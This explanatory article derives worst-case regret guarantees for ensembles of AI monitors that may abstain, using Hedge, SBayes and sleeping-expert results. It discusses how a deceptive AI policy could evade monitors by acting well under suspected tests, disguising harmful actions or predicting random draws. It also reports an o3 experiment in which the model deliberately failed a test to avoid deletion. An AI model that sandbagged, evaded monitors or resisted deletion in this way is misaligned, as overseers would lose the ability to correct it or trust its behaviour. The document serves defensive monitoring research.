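# Worst-case guarantees for ensembles of AI monitors that may abstain

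## What would a worst-case guarantee for a set of monitors promise?

An AI monitor is a system, often a language model itself, that examines what another AI system does or proposes to do and judges whether it is harmful. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read its internal coding agents' tool use and internal reasoning after a session ends, and to send suspicious cases to people for review. An operator can also use several monitors. Monitors with different training or information will make different mistakes, and some may do better to abstain on cases outside their competence. The operator then needs a rule for combining their judgements into one decision when some are missing.

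Online learning theory, the study of sequential decisions with feedback in between, has such rules. It grew out of work by Blackwell, Hannan and others in the 1950s, and the branch that matters here, prediction with expert advice, took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its theorems hold for every sequence of events, including one that an opponent designs to do damage. This makes them a natural candidate for overseeing an AI system that may be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well when it expects scrutiny and pursues something else when it does not. How much harm the theorems can prevent depends on which quantity they bound.

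### One round

Call the AI system under watch the policy. The monitors, together with the rule that combines their judgements, form the ensemble. Each action the policy proposes starts a new round:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as running a command or sending a file.
2. Each monitor calls the action harmful or harmless, or gives a probability that it is harmful, or abstains.
3. The rule turns these judgements into a decision to allow the action or to block it.
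4. The truth about the action comes out, in which case the operator can score the decision and every monitor's judgement, or it stays hidden.

The ensemble can make two kinds of error: allowing a harmful action (a missed harm) or stopping a harmless one (a false block). Each error counts as a loss, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each round. In the simplest scoring, either error has a loss of 1 and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If a monitor gives a probability of harm, its loss is the distance between that probability and the truth (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so a 90% warning about a harmless action has a loss of 0.9. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, justify this choice by imagining a forecaster who predicts by tossing a coin with that bias. The loss is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The operator can weight the errors differently,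 such as 1 for a missed harm and 0.05 for a false block, as long as the loss in any one round has an upper limit.

The running example has N = 16 monitors and T = 1,000,000 proposed actions. A hundred agents that each act every ten seconds would propose that many in only about 28 hours. For now, we assume that all 16 monitors judge every action and that we always find out which judgment was correct.

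### Guarantees from samples and guarantees for every sequence

Suppose an operator stages 3,000 harmful actions and a monitor catches all of them. If the harmful actions in deployment come from the same source as the staged ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in a thousand. This is a statistical guarantee, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the source is the same. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard textbook on the subject, describes the classical assumption as a stationary random process, meaning a source of events whose statistical properties stay the same over time, so that past frequencies are evidence about future ones.

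That assumption is hard to defend for a deceptive policy, because the policy itself chooses the later cases. It can propose only harmless actions for as long as it suspects a test, or find a kind of harmful action that nobody thought to stage. Some evidence suggests that current models could do the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, and that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict risk afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately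 failed. One staged test of one model is weak evidence about how often this happens. But an operator who wants a guarantee needs a reason to believe that it does not happen, and a clean test record is not such a reason, since a deceptive policy would produce the same record.

A worst-case guarantee drops the assumption. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi allow any mechanism to generate the events, including one that adapts to the forecaster's behaviour. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues observe that no prediction method beats random guessing in the worst case, so the guarantee can no longer be absolute. An opponent could propose a harmful action whenever the ensemble is more likely to allow it, and a harmless one whenever the ensemble is more likely to block it. The ensemble would then lose at least half a unit per round in expectation, or 500,000 over the million actions, however it combines its monitors.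 Ruling out this opponent requires an assumption about the policy.

### Regret, and two kinds of opponent

What a theorem can do is compare. An opponent that makes every action unpredictable makes it unpredictable for the monitors too. So the theory measures the ensemble against a comparator, here the single monitor with the lowest total loss once all the rounds are over, and defines

regret = (total loss of the ensemble) − (total loss of the best monitor).

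Nobody knows in advance which monitor that will be. Freund and Schapire introduced the rule described below in their 1997 paper, *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They illustrate the problem with a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him. He divides his stake among them before each race, and hopes to end the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend from the start. Under a good rule, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

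Worst-case theorems also have to specify what the adversary knows. An oblivious adversary fixes its whole sequence of moves before the first round. An adaptive adversary may base each move on all earlier rounds, including the ensemble's past decisions. Neither knows the ensemble's random draws in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the distinction disappears if the ensemble uses no randomness, since an adversary who knows the rule can then compute every decision beforehand and learns nothing by watching. A policy that blindly carries out a plan fixed during training is close to the oblivious case, while one that adjusts to which of its proposals get through is adaptive.

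### Hedge

In an easier version of the problem, one of the 16 monitors never errs, but nobody knows which. The ensemble can follow the majority of the monitors that have made no errors so far. Each time this majority is wrong, at least half of those monitors are eliminated, so at most 8 remain after one error, 4 after two, and 1 after four. The ensemble therefore makes at most log₂ 16 = 4 errors, however many rounds there are.

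All real monitors eventually err, and once they all have, this rule has none left to follow. The obvious fix is to reduce a monitor's influence after an error instead of removing it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse a weighted majority vote in which each error multiplies a monitor's weight by a constant. If the constant is one half, their bound for 16 monitors is about 2.4 times the best monitor's errors, plus 10. That is a weak guarantee when the best monitor makes thousands of errors, and better tuning cannot bring the factor below 2. To see why, suppose one monitor calls everything harmful and another calls everything harmless. An opponent that can compute the ensemble's decision can make it wrong every time, while one of the two monitors is wrong at most half the time. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, stresses that even an oblivious adversary can fool a deterministic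 rule in this way.

The remedy is to randomise. Freund and Schapire's rule, Hedge, starts every monitor with weight 1. In each round the ensemble draws one monitor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its recommendation. Once the correct answer is known, Hedge multiplies each monitor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a small positive number called the learning rate. A monitor that judged correctly keeps its weight, and one that erred loses a fixed fraction of it.

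The usual choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which recent work such as *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) still uses. For 16 monitors and a million actions, η is about 0.0047, so a single error reduces a monitor's weight by less than half a percent. A monitor must make about 147 more errors than a rival before its weight falls to half the rival's. With 1,000 more errors than the rival, it has less than a hundredth of the rival's weight. Hedge is designed to shift weight slowly because an opponent could exploit a rule that switched sharply between monitors based on a few rounds.

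With this learning rate, and losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the ensemble's expected regret satisfies

regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2)

for every sequence of events. In the running example the right-hand side is about 1,177. Over a million actions, then, the ensemble's expected loss exceeds that of the best of the 16 monitors by at most 1,177 units, or roughly 0.12% of the number of actions.

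### Why the bound holds

The proof uses the sum of all the monitors' weights, which starts at N. A monitor with total loss L ends with weight e^(−ηL), so if L* is the best monitor's total loss, the final sum is at least e^(−ηL*), however large the other monitors' losses are.

At the same time, the sum has to fall whenever the ensemble does badly. The ensemble's expected loss in a round is large exactly when the monitors that hold most of the weight are wrong, and those are the monitors whose weights Hedge then cuts. An inequality due to Hoeffding makes this precise: in each round the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the ensemble's expected loss, minus a correction of η²/8. Adding up T rounds, writing L for the ensemble's total expected loss, and comparing with the floor that the best monitor provides gives

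−ηL* − ln N ≤ −ηL + η²T/8,

and therefore

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

These steps don't depend on where the losses came from, so the result covers a hostile sequence as well as a random one. The term (ln N)/η accounts for the loss incurred while finding out which monitor is good, and it grows if the rule learns too slowly. Learning too fast instead increases ηT/8, which accounts for the loss from overreacting. The recommended η makes the two terms equal, at about 589 each in the example.

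The same argument works against an adaptive adversary. Hedge's probabilities depend on the monitors' past losses, not on which monitor the ensemble drew, so watching the draws does not help an opponent exceed this bound. Freund and Schapire even let the opponent choose the losses knowing the current weights. The limit of 1,177 would still hold against a policy that had stolen the ensemble's code and all its weights, as long as the policy could not predict the next draw.

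The figure of 1,177 concerns expected loss, and the actual total varies with the ensemble's random draws. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's high-probability version adds √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) for a chance δ of failure, which raises the limit to about 2,695 for 99% certainty. That probability is only over the ensemble's draws and requires no assumption about the policy. Choosing η also requires knowing T, the number of actions, in advance. An operator who does not know T can shrink η over the rounds, but the bound on expected regret then roughly doubles, to 2,355.

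No rule can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the truth about each action is a fair coin toss and all 16 monitors guess at random. Any ensemble then has an expected loss of 500,000, and so does each monitor. But the luckiest of the 16 will on average lose about 880 less, because the best of several random totals is better than a typical one. Some regret of this size is therefore unavoidable. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, for large N and T, no randomised rule can improve on √((T ln N)/2) by more than a vanishing fraction.

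The bound also grows slowly with the number of monitors. Going from 16 to 1,600 raises it only from 1,177 to about 1,921. This is the best argument for a large and varied set, because an extra monitor raises the bound only slightly if it proves useless, and the ensemble soon relies on it if it proves to be the best one.

### How much a relative bound is worth

A bound of this kind is relative to the best monitor, so it guarantees little if every monitor is poor. If the best of the 16 errs on 200,000 actions, the theorem only limits the ensemble to 201,177 expected errors. Reweighting also cannot remove a blind spot that all 16 monitors share.

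The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the million actions are harmful, that each error of either kind adds 1 to the loss, and that the best available monitor calls every action harmless. Its total loss is 1,000. The guarantee then allows the ensemble a loss of up to 2,177, so the ensemble could let through all 1,000 harmful actions and still be well within the guarantee.

The guarantee is much stronger when one of the monitors is good. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the operator knows the best monitor's total loss L* in advance and sets η accordingly, regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. (Without that knowledge, the main term about doubles.) If the best monitor makes only 50 errors in the million, the regret bound is about 19. The ensemble then makes at most 70 errors on average, counting both kinds, so it catches at least 930 of the 1,000 harmful actions on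 average. Most of this protection comes from the good monitor, but Hedge provides it without the operator having to know beforehand which of the 16 is best.

Even this guarantee depends on conditions that monitoring an AI system may not meet. Hedge needs a judgement from every monitor in every round, but monitors may abstain. Freund, Schapire and colleagues call such part-time predictors specialists in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. When no monitor has judged every action, the "best monitor" is no longer an obvious standard of comparison. The theorem still holds if the AI's policy adapts, but it scores each monitor on the actions the policy actually proposed, and the policy might have proposed quite different ones had that monitor been in charge. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) remarks that regret is a much clearer benchmark against oblivious adversaries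 for this sort of reason. Hedge also updates its weights using the truth about each action, which in practice often emerges only if someone pays for a check. Finally, the guarantee concerns total loss over a million rounds, so it allows early mistakes to be offset by later accuracy, which is inadequate where a single missed harm is irreversible.

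## How can monitors that sometimes abstain be combined?

A monitor that abstains has no loss in that round, so Hedge has nothing to base its new weight on. Blum (1997) faced this problem in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, with a program that predicted the details of a computer scientist's meetings. He called his predictors specialists because each covered one narrow kind of event, such as meetings with graduate students, and abstained on everything else. On 1,685 calendar events, a weighted vote of specialists got the location right 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the decision-tree system then in use. When Blum fixed all the weights at 1, average accuracy over four such tasks fell from 63% to 52%.

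Freund and colleagues turned the idea into a game against an adversary. Each round has five steps:

1. The adversary chooses which specialists are awake, meaning that they give a prediction. The rest are asleep.
2. The adversary chooses what each awake specialist predicts.
3. The ensemble makes its own prediction.
4. The adversary chooses the truth.
5. The ensemble and the awake specialists incur their losses. Sleeping specialists incur none.

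The adversary controls both the monitors and the truth, so a guarantee in this game holds regardless of how good the monitors are, how similar their mistakes are, or why they abstain. It covers a monitor that runs out of time as well as one that abstains because the policy deliberately chose an action the monitor isn't competent to judge.

The comparator has to change too. Freund and colleagues compare the ensemble with the best fixed mixture of specialists, defined by weights u₁, …, u_N that add up to 1. In each round, the mixture uses only the specialists that are awake and scales up their weights to add to 1 again. For example, if u puts half its weight on a monitor that reads code and half on one that watches network traffic, the mixture uses only the code monitor whenever the network monitor is asleep.

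### SBayes

Their simplest rule, SBayes, works with probabilities of harm and scores them by log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of a 90% chance of harm has a log loss of 0.105 if the action is harmful and 2.303 if it is harmless. Log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster that is certain and wrong has an infinite loss.

SBayes starts every monitor with weight 1/N. Write p_i for monitor i's current weight and x_i for its probability of harm. The ensemble's prediction m is the weighted average over the awake monitors,

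m = (sum of p_i x_i over awake monitors) / (sum of p_i over awake monitors).

Once the action is known to be harmful or harmless, SBayes multiplies each awake monitor's weight by x_i/m if it was harmful, and by (1 − x_i)/(1 − m) if it was harmless. It leaves the weights of sleeping monitors unchanged and has no learning rate to set.

Three monitors, A, B and C, each start with weight 1/3. A abstains, B gives a 0.9 probability of harm and C gives 0.2, so the weighted average of B's and C's probabilities, m, is 0.55. The action proves harmful. B's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.9/0.55 ≈ 0.545, C's becomes 1/3 × 0.2/0.55 ≈ 0.121, and A's stays at 0.333. The weights still sum to 1 because SBayes only moves weight among the monitors that gave a probability.

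When a monitor is the only one awake, m equals x_i, so its weight doesn't change, however wrong it was. SBayes lowers a monitor's weight only when another awake monitor did better. An operator who wants to find out which monitors are bad therefore needs them to overlap.

### The theorem and its proof

Write E for the set of awake monitors in a round and u(E) for the comparator's total weight on them. Theorem 1 of Freund and colleagues holds for every sequence of awake sets, predictions and outcomes, and for every comparator u:

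Σ u(E) × (ensemble's log loss) ≤ Σ Σ_awake u_i × (monitor i's log loss) + RE(u‖p₁).

The outer sums run over all rounds. The last term is the relative entropy between u and the starting weights p₁, where

RE(u‖p) = Σ u_i ln(u_i / p_i).

Relative entropy measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise.

The proof follows this distance from round to round. Suppose the action was harmful. Only the awake monitors' weights have changed, each by the factor x_i/m, so the relative entropy between u and the ensemble's weights has fallen by

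Σ_awake u_i ln(x_i/m) = u(E) × (−ln m) − Σ_awake u_i × (−ln x_i).

The first term on the right is u(E) times the ensemble's log loss, and the second is the awake monitors' log loss, weighted by u. A harmless action gives the same equation with 1 − x_i and 1 − m in place of x_i and m. So whenever the ensemble does worse than the comparator, its weights move towards the comparator's, and the relative entropy falls by the difference between the two terms. The sum of these differences over all rounds is the total fall in relative entropy. This cannot exceed the starting value, because relative entropy is never negative, and the theorem follows.

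If u puts all its weight on one monitor, u(E) is 1 when that monitor is awake and 0 when it is asleep, and the relative entropy from equal starting weights is ln N. So over the rounds when a monitor is awake, the ensemble's total log loss exceeds that monitor's by at most ln N. For 16 monitors, this limit is 2.77 in total over all million actions. The same limit follows from the weights, because a monitor's weight is always 1/N multiplied by e to the power of (ensemble's log loss − monitor's log loss), with both losses summed over the rounds when it is awake, and no weight can exceed 1.

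The theorem also covers monitors that divide the actions among themselves. Suppose exactly one of four monitors is awake for each action, and let u give each of the four weight 1/4. Then u(E) is always 1/4. Multiplying the theorem's inequality by 4 shows that the ensemble's log loss over all million actions exceeds the four monitors' combined loss by at most 4 ln(16/4), or about 5.5, even if the operator does not know which four they are.

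The limit of 2.77 is in units of log loss, so it can't be compared directly with Hedge's 1,177. If the ensemble blocks an action whenever m is at least 1/2, each error has a log loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. The number of errors on a monitor's awake rounds is then at most (its log loss + 2.77)/0.69. For a monitor that is always certain and always right, that is 4 errors, the same as for the majority rule with one perfect monitor. But a more cautious monitor that gives every harmless action a 1% probability of harm accumulates a log loss of about 10,000 over a million actions. The limit then rises to about 14,500 errors, even though the monitor's probabilities were always on the correct side of 1/2. The corollary therefore gives a strong limit on errors only when some monitor is both accurate and confident.

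### A rule that misses no harm

Missed harms are usually worse than false blocks, so 1/2 is an odd threshold. The rule below follows from the theorem, though Freund and colleagues do not state it. Suppose that one of the 16 monitors, nobody knows which, is always right and completely certain when it is awake. SBayes multiplies that monitor's weight by 1/m or 1/(1 − m), both at least 1, in rounds when it is awake and leaves the weight unchanged otherwise, so the weight never falls below 1/16.

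When this monitor is awake and the action is harmful, it gives a probability of 1, so m is at least 1/16. An ensemble that blocks every action with m ≥ 1/16 therefore blocks every harmful action in the rounds when this monitor is awake.

Each false block in those rounds adds at least −ln(15/16), or about 0.0645, to the ensemble's log loss, and the corollary limits the total log loss there to ln 16. There can therefore be at most 42 false blocks (ln 16 divided by 0.0645, rounded down). If all the monitors give only probabilities of 0 or 1, the limit is 15, because each false block reduces the weight of at least one mistaken monitor to zero.

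This guarantee covers only the rounds when the perfect monitor is awake. To cover every action, a reliable monitor must always be awake. Blum assumed that r of the specialists are infallible and that at least one of them is awake each time. With r = 4 and the same threshold, the theorem guarantees no missed harms and at most 85 false blocks in the million actions.

The guarantee is lost if the good monitor is certain and wrong even once. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 0 of being harmful, SBayes multiplies its weight by 0/m, and no later success can restore the weight. The theorem is still true, but the monitor's log loss is now infinite, so it no longer limits anything.

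The operator could round every probability into the range from 0.1 to 0.9. A correct judgement of 0.1 or 0.9 still never lowers a monitor's weight, and an error now divides the weight by at most 9. The threshold must then be low enough to allow for the errors that the good monitor might make. This moves it towards 0.1, a level that every action reaches because m can no longer fall below it. By the same derivation, the limit on false blocks is 48 if the good monitor never errs, 802 if it errs once, about 10,400 if it errs twice and about 123,000 if it errs three times. With four errors, the limit exceeds the million actions. (These limits leave out the rounds when the good monitor itself is wrong.) Requiring no missed harms, beyond those that the good monitor itself misses, is therefore practical only if that monitor is very nearly perfect.

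Two other rules are less brittle. Blum's own rule, a variant of an algorithm called Winnow, changes weights only when the ensemble errs. It then halves the weight of each awake specialist that was wrong and multiplies the weight of each one that was right by 3/2. (In his experiments, Blum also halved the weights of specialists that were wrong when the ensemble was right.) He proves that the rule makes at most 2r log_{3/2}(3n) errors, where n is the largest number of specialists awake at once. For n = 16 and r = 4, that is at most 76 errors, counting both kinds. If a specialist assumed to be infallible does err, its weight may be halved, and Blum estimates that this leads to at most about four more errors by the ensemble. His bound also doesn't depend on the total number of specialists. In one calendar run there were 59,731 by the end, but only 561 of them made a prediction on the last event.

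The other is SAbs, which Freund and colleagues obtain by converting a rule for absolute loss, the scoring used earlier with Hedge. If a monitor makes 50 errors while awake, SAbs with a learning rate of 0.4 averages at most about 63 errors on those rounds. A monitor's errors therefore weaken the guarantee in proportion rather than destroying it. However, all 63 errors could be missed harms.

### The abstention trick

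Freund and colleagues show that their conversion works for the family of rules whose proofs track relative entropy. In a more general method, which *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) calls the abstention trick, the operator treats each sleeping monitor as if it had made the ensemble's own prediction and then runs an ordinary rule for monitors that are always awake.

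This sounds circular, because the ensemble's prediction depends on what the monitors predict. But the prediction m only has to satisfy

m = (sum of p_i x_i over awake monitors) + (total weight of sleeping monitors) × m,

and the one solution is the weighted average of the awake monitors. In the example above, A counts as having given 0.55, and the average of 0.55, 0.9 and 0.2 is indeed 0.55.

*MetaCURL* (2024) gives a short argument for why it works to assign a sleeping monitor the ensemble's loss. The round then adds nothing to the regret against that monitor, so the regret over all rounds equals the regret over the monitor's awake rounds, and any bound on the first also bounds the second. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, credit the trick to Chernov and Vovk. In the algorithm from Chernov and Vovk's *Prediction with expert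 evaluators' advice* (2009), an awake expert's weight rises if it did better than the ensemble and falls if it did worse.

Combined with Hedge, the trick limits the ensemble's expected regret to 1,177 against each of the 16 monitors over the rounds when that monitor was awake. For a monitor that judged nearly all million actions, this is as good as before. For one that judged only 10,000, an excess of 1,177 is nearly 12% of its rounds. Ideally the bound would grow with the square root of the number of awake rounds instead of the square root of T. Sun and colleagues prove such a bound for a version of Hedge that gives each monitor its own learning rate and adjusts it over time. In the running example, their limit is about 11 times the square root of the number of awake rounds, or roughly 350 for a monitor that was awake 1,000 times and 1,100 for one that was awake 10,000 times. It beats plain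 Hedge only for monitors that were awake in fewer than about 11,400 of the million rounds. The constants are probably loose, but as they stand, neither bound guarantees much for a monitor that is rarely awake. The SBayes limit of 2.77 avoids this problem because it is the same for any number of awake rounds.

A separate model can decide when a monitor should abstain. Pfitzner and colleagues combine 11 temperature forecasts for 33 weather stations in France. Four of the forecasts are deliberately biased towards cold or heat. They do badly on average, so an ordinary combination rule soon gives them almost no weight, even though they are useful in exactly the cold snaps and heat waves that the other forecasts miss. The researchers trained a separate model to predict when each biased forecast would help, and excluded that forecast the rest of the time. This reduced both the average error and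 the number of large errors. An operator could similarly use a monitor that raises too many alarms only for the kinds of action on which its alarms tend to be right. But unlike the weather, an AI might disguise its harmful actions as ones for which that monitor is not used.

### Guarantees for every group of actions

If only 1% of the proposed actions involve passwords or keys, a monitor could fail on most of them and still look excellent overall. To require good performance on each such group separately, the operator can create one specialist for every pair of a monitor and a group. The specialist gives the monitor's judgement when the action belongs to the group and abstains otherwise.

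With 16 monitors and 50 groups there are 800 pairs, and the SBayes corollary applies to each. On every group, the ensemble's log loss exceeds that of the best monitor for that group by at most ln 800, or 6.68. The groups may overlap, and a different monitor may be best for each. The threshold rule also applies. If some monitor is perfect on only one of the groups, blocking whenever m is at least 1/800 misses no harm in that group and produces at most 5,344 false blocks there. The operator doesn't need to know which monitor or group this is.

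Intervals of time can also serve as groups. Freund and colleagues create a specialist for each expert and each interval of rounds, which lets the ensemble adapt when a different expert becomes the best. Their method needs only N stored weights, although the number of intervals is unlimited. If the best of the 16 monitors changes twice during the million actions, the extra log loss is at most a little over 100. The method is therefore a reasonable defence against a monitor that is reliable for months and then deteriorates.

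The operator must be able to tell whether an action belongs to a group before deciding on it, as with "touches a password file" or "sends data outside the company". "Harmful actions" cannot be a group, so the method can turn a bound on all errors into a bound on missed harms only through groups in which harm is common.

Sun and colleagues instead use the same pairs to train a single predictor that does well on every group, assuming the examples are independent draws from a fixed source. In 2022, Tosh and Hsu had given a procedure for this setting whose excess error on a group shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in the group. Sun and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the same procedure's excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. For 800 pairs and a group with 10,000 examples, the slower rate gives 2.6% and the faster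 rate 0.07%, leaving out constants. The faster rate holds if, for example, the truth is never close to a coin toss given what the predictor can see, and the best possible classifier for the group is among the candidates. It also holds if the best candidate for the group beats every rival by a clear margin in each region whose points all belong to the same groups. They give a counterexample to show that a clear margin on average over the group is not enough.

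They also prove that the obvious alternative, a separate predictor for each combination of groups, performs poorly when there are many groups. Fifty overlapping groups could produce up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, most of them with no examples. A monitoring operator would find the faster rate hard to rely on, though, because a deceptive policy can change the source of the examples at will. The operator can still use the bound on sleeping regret that appears as a step in their proof, because it holds against any opponent.

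### Comparing with the best ordering

All the guarantees so far compare the ensemble with a monitor, or a mixture of monitors, on the rounds when that monitor or mixture was awake. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, argue that an operator who knew how reliable each monitor was should rank them and always follow the highest-ranked one that is awake. They therefore compare the ensemble with the best fixed ordering in hindsight. An ordering gives an answer whenever at least one monitor is awake, and every round counts equally.

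A mixture can approximate an ordering by giving the first monitor nearly all the weight, the second a small fraction ε, the third ε², and so on. But the guarantee for mixtures counts each round in proportion to u(E). With ε = 0.01, a round in which the first monitor sleeps and the second is awake counts for about 1% of a normal round. In the limit, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the bound gives no weight to rounds when the top monitor is asleep, which are the rounds when the rest of the ordering matters.

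An ensemble can in principle compete with the best ordering of its N monitors. It treats each of the N! orderings as a monitor that never abstains, and runs Hedge on them. For 16 monitors, the regret is at most √((T ln 16!)/2), or about 3,916 over the million actions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on the growth rate of this bound, √(T N ln N), by more than a constant factor. In their proof, an adversary runs a series of contests. In each contest, all but two monitors abstain, and a coin toss decides which of the two does better in each round. The adversary chooses the pairs so that a single ordering ranks the winner of every contest above the loser.

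Hedge becomes impractical with many monitors because it has to update a weight for every ordering of them after every action. Eight monitors have only 40,320 orderings, which is easy to handle, but 16 have about 21 trillion. Assuming RP ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, Kleinberg and colleagues ruled out one class of efficient methods, those that draw an ordering at random without checking which monitors are abstaining.

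Kanade and Steinke (2012), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, extend the obstacle to all efficient methods. They show that any such method with low regret against orderings could learn disjunctions, which are rules of the form "answer yes if feature 3 is present or feature 7 is absent". They create two specialists for each feature, one awake when the feature is present and one awake when it is absent, plus a specialist that is always awake. Following the always-awake specialist means answering no, and following any other means answering yes. An ordering then answers yes exactly when it ranks some awake feature specialist above the always-awake one. Every ordering therefore acts as a disjunction, and every disjunction can be expressed this way.

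An efficient algorithm for learning disjunctions from data that no disjunction fits perfectly would in turn give one for learning DNF formulas, which are "or" combinations of "and" conditions, from random examples. Leslie Valiant posed that problem in 1984, and *Dying Experts* (2019) still describes it as open. The hardness result holds even for an oblivious adversary. It does not affect SBayes or the other rules of Freund and colleagues, which remain fast because they use an easier comparator, but that advantage is limited to choosing single monitors. *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2015) shows that the same obstacle appears in many natural problems where each option combines several parts, some of which may be unavailable.

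One way around the obstacle is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives efficient algorithms with approximate regret bounds, which allow the ensemble a constant multiple of the best ordering's loss. Another way is to weaken the adversary. If each monitor's results come from a fixed random source, Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is enough to follow the awake monitor with the best average so far. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose the cases and the pool of available experts, but assumes a fixed probability distribution for the correct answer given the case. That assumption is reasonable for medical images, but less so for a policy that can find a new kind of harmful action that looks just like an old harmless one.

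Kanade and Steinke also mention a simple method for small sets of monitors. The operator runs a separate copy of Hedge for each combination of awake monitors that occurs. Each copy's regret is measured against the best monitor for its combination, a standard at least as demanding as following any ordering. If the million actions involve only 20 combinations, and the operator can tune each copy to the number of actions it will handle, the total regret is at most about 5,265. This is slightly worse than the limit for 21 trillion orderings, and the method needs very little computation. But the bound grows with the square root of the number of combinations, and reaches about 301,000 if all 65,535 possible combinations occur.

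## Do the bounds survive a policy that adapts to its monitors?

The bounds proved so far still hold against a policy that adapts to its monitors, as long as it cannot predict the ensemble's random draws. But adaptation changes what the bounds mean, because they compare the ensemble with a monitor judged on actions that the policy chose partly in response to the ensemble's decisions.

### When the ensemble needs randomness

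The SBayes theorem involves no randomness. Its proof adds up changes in relative entropy along whatever sequence of judgements and outcomes occurred, so the bound holds whether the policy planned that sequence in advance or adapted as it went. If the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses, other rules that output a probability of harm can also avoid random draws, and their bounds then hold with certainty. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, point out that such a rule can output the weighted average of the experts' predictions instead of picking one expert at random.

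The ensemble outputs a probability, but an operator must either block an action or allow it. The ensemble can block at random with that probability. A fixed threshold, such as blocking whenever SBayes gives at least 1/2, avoids the randomness but has only the weaker error bounds derived earlier.

If the policy can predict every draw, the ensemble is in effect deterministic. With the earlier pair of monitors, one calling everything harmful and the other everything harmless, the policy could then force a regret of at least 500,000, whereas Hedge's bound for two monitors is 589. If the policy can predict only some draws, the damage is limited. Hedge's proof bounds the average loss under the current weights, and knowing the draw in a round lets the policy raise the actual loss in that round above the average by at most 1. If the policy knows the draw in 10,000 of the million rounds, the bound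 for 16 monitors rises from 1,177 to 11,177.

The random draws also have to be new each round. Hutter and Poland study a rule that subtracts a random amount from each expert's total loss and follows the expert with the lowest result. Against an oblivious adversary, the rule can draw these amounts once, before the first round, and have the same expected loss as if it drew them again every round. But an adaptive adversary may work out the original amounts from past decisions and use them to force a large loss.

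Hutter and Poland prove that their bounds on expected loss against oblivious adversaries also hold against adaptive ones when the random draws are made anew in every round. They argue backwards from the last round. At any point, the losses so far are fixed and the remaining draws are independent of the earlier ones, so the worst possible continuation does not depend on the earlier draws, and the adversary gains nothing by watching them. The argument assumes that every expert's loss becomes known after each round. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* makes a similar change to a rule that sometimes asks for help. To cover adaptive adversaries, the rule decides independently in each round whether to ask, instead of spreading a fixed number of requests over the rounds.

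### What ordinary regret leaves out

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that ordinary regret assumes the opponent reacts to the ensemble's decisions while the comparator secretly makes different ones, a situation no operator could be in. They add that a rule can achieve low regret by raising its comparators' losses. Suppose one choice always provokes the opponent into a response that causes a loss of 1 whatever the rule does next. A rule that keeps making this choice has almost no regret, even though its loss is almost the largest possible.

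*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* calls this comparator the "best-observed" option and similarly warns that if an algorithm always picks option 1, option 2 may look much better, even though option 1 might have looked better if the algorithm had always picked option 2. Slivkins still considers such guarantees meaningful when the algorithm's choices have little effect on the best option's total cost. This condition holds for an oblivious policy but may be far from true for one that responds to being blocked.

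A low-regret policy can even behave worse than a high-regret one. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player always gains by defecting in the current round but both do better if both cooperate. In its version, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting, with an average payoff of 0.2 each. Two who use tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) get 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat's ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting would have given a higher payoff in every round and ordinary regret does not count the retaliation that would have followed.

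### Policy regret and the impossibility theorem

Arora and colleagues propose a measure that includes the opponent's reaction. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on every choice up to then. In our setting, a choice is the monitor that the ensemble follows in a round. If X₁, X₂, … are the ensemble's actual choices, then

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

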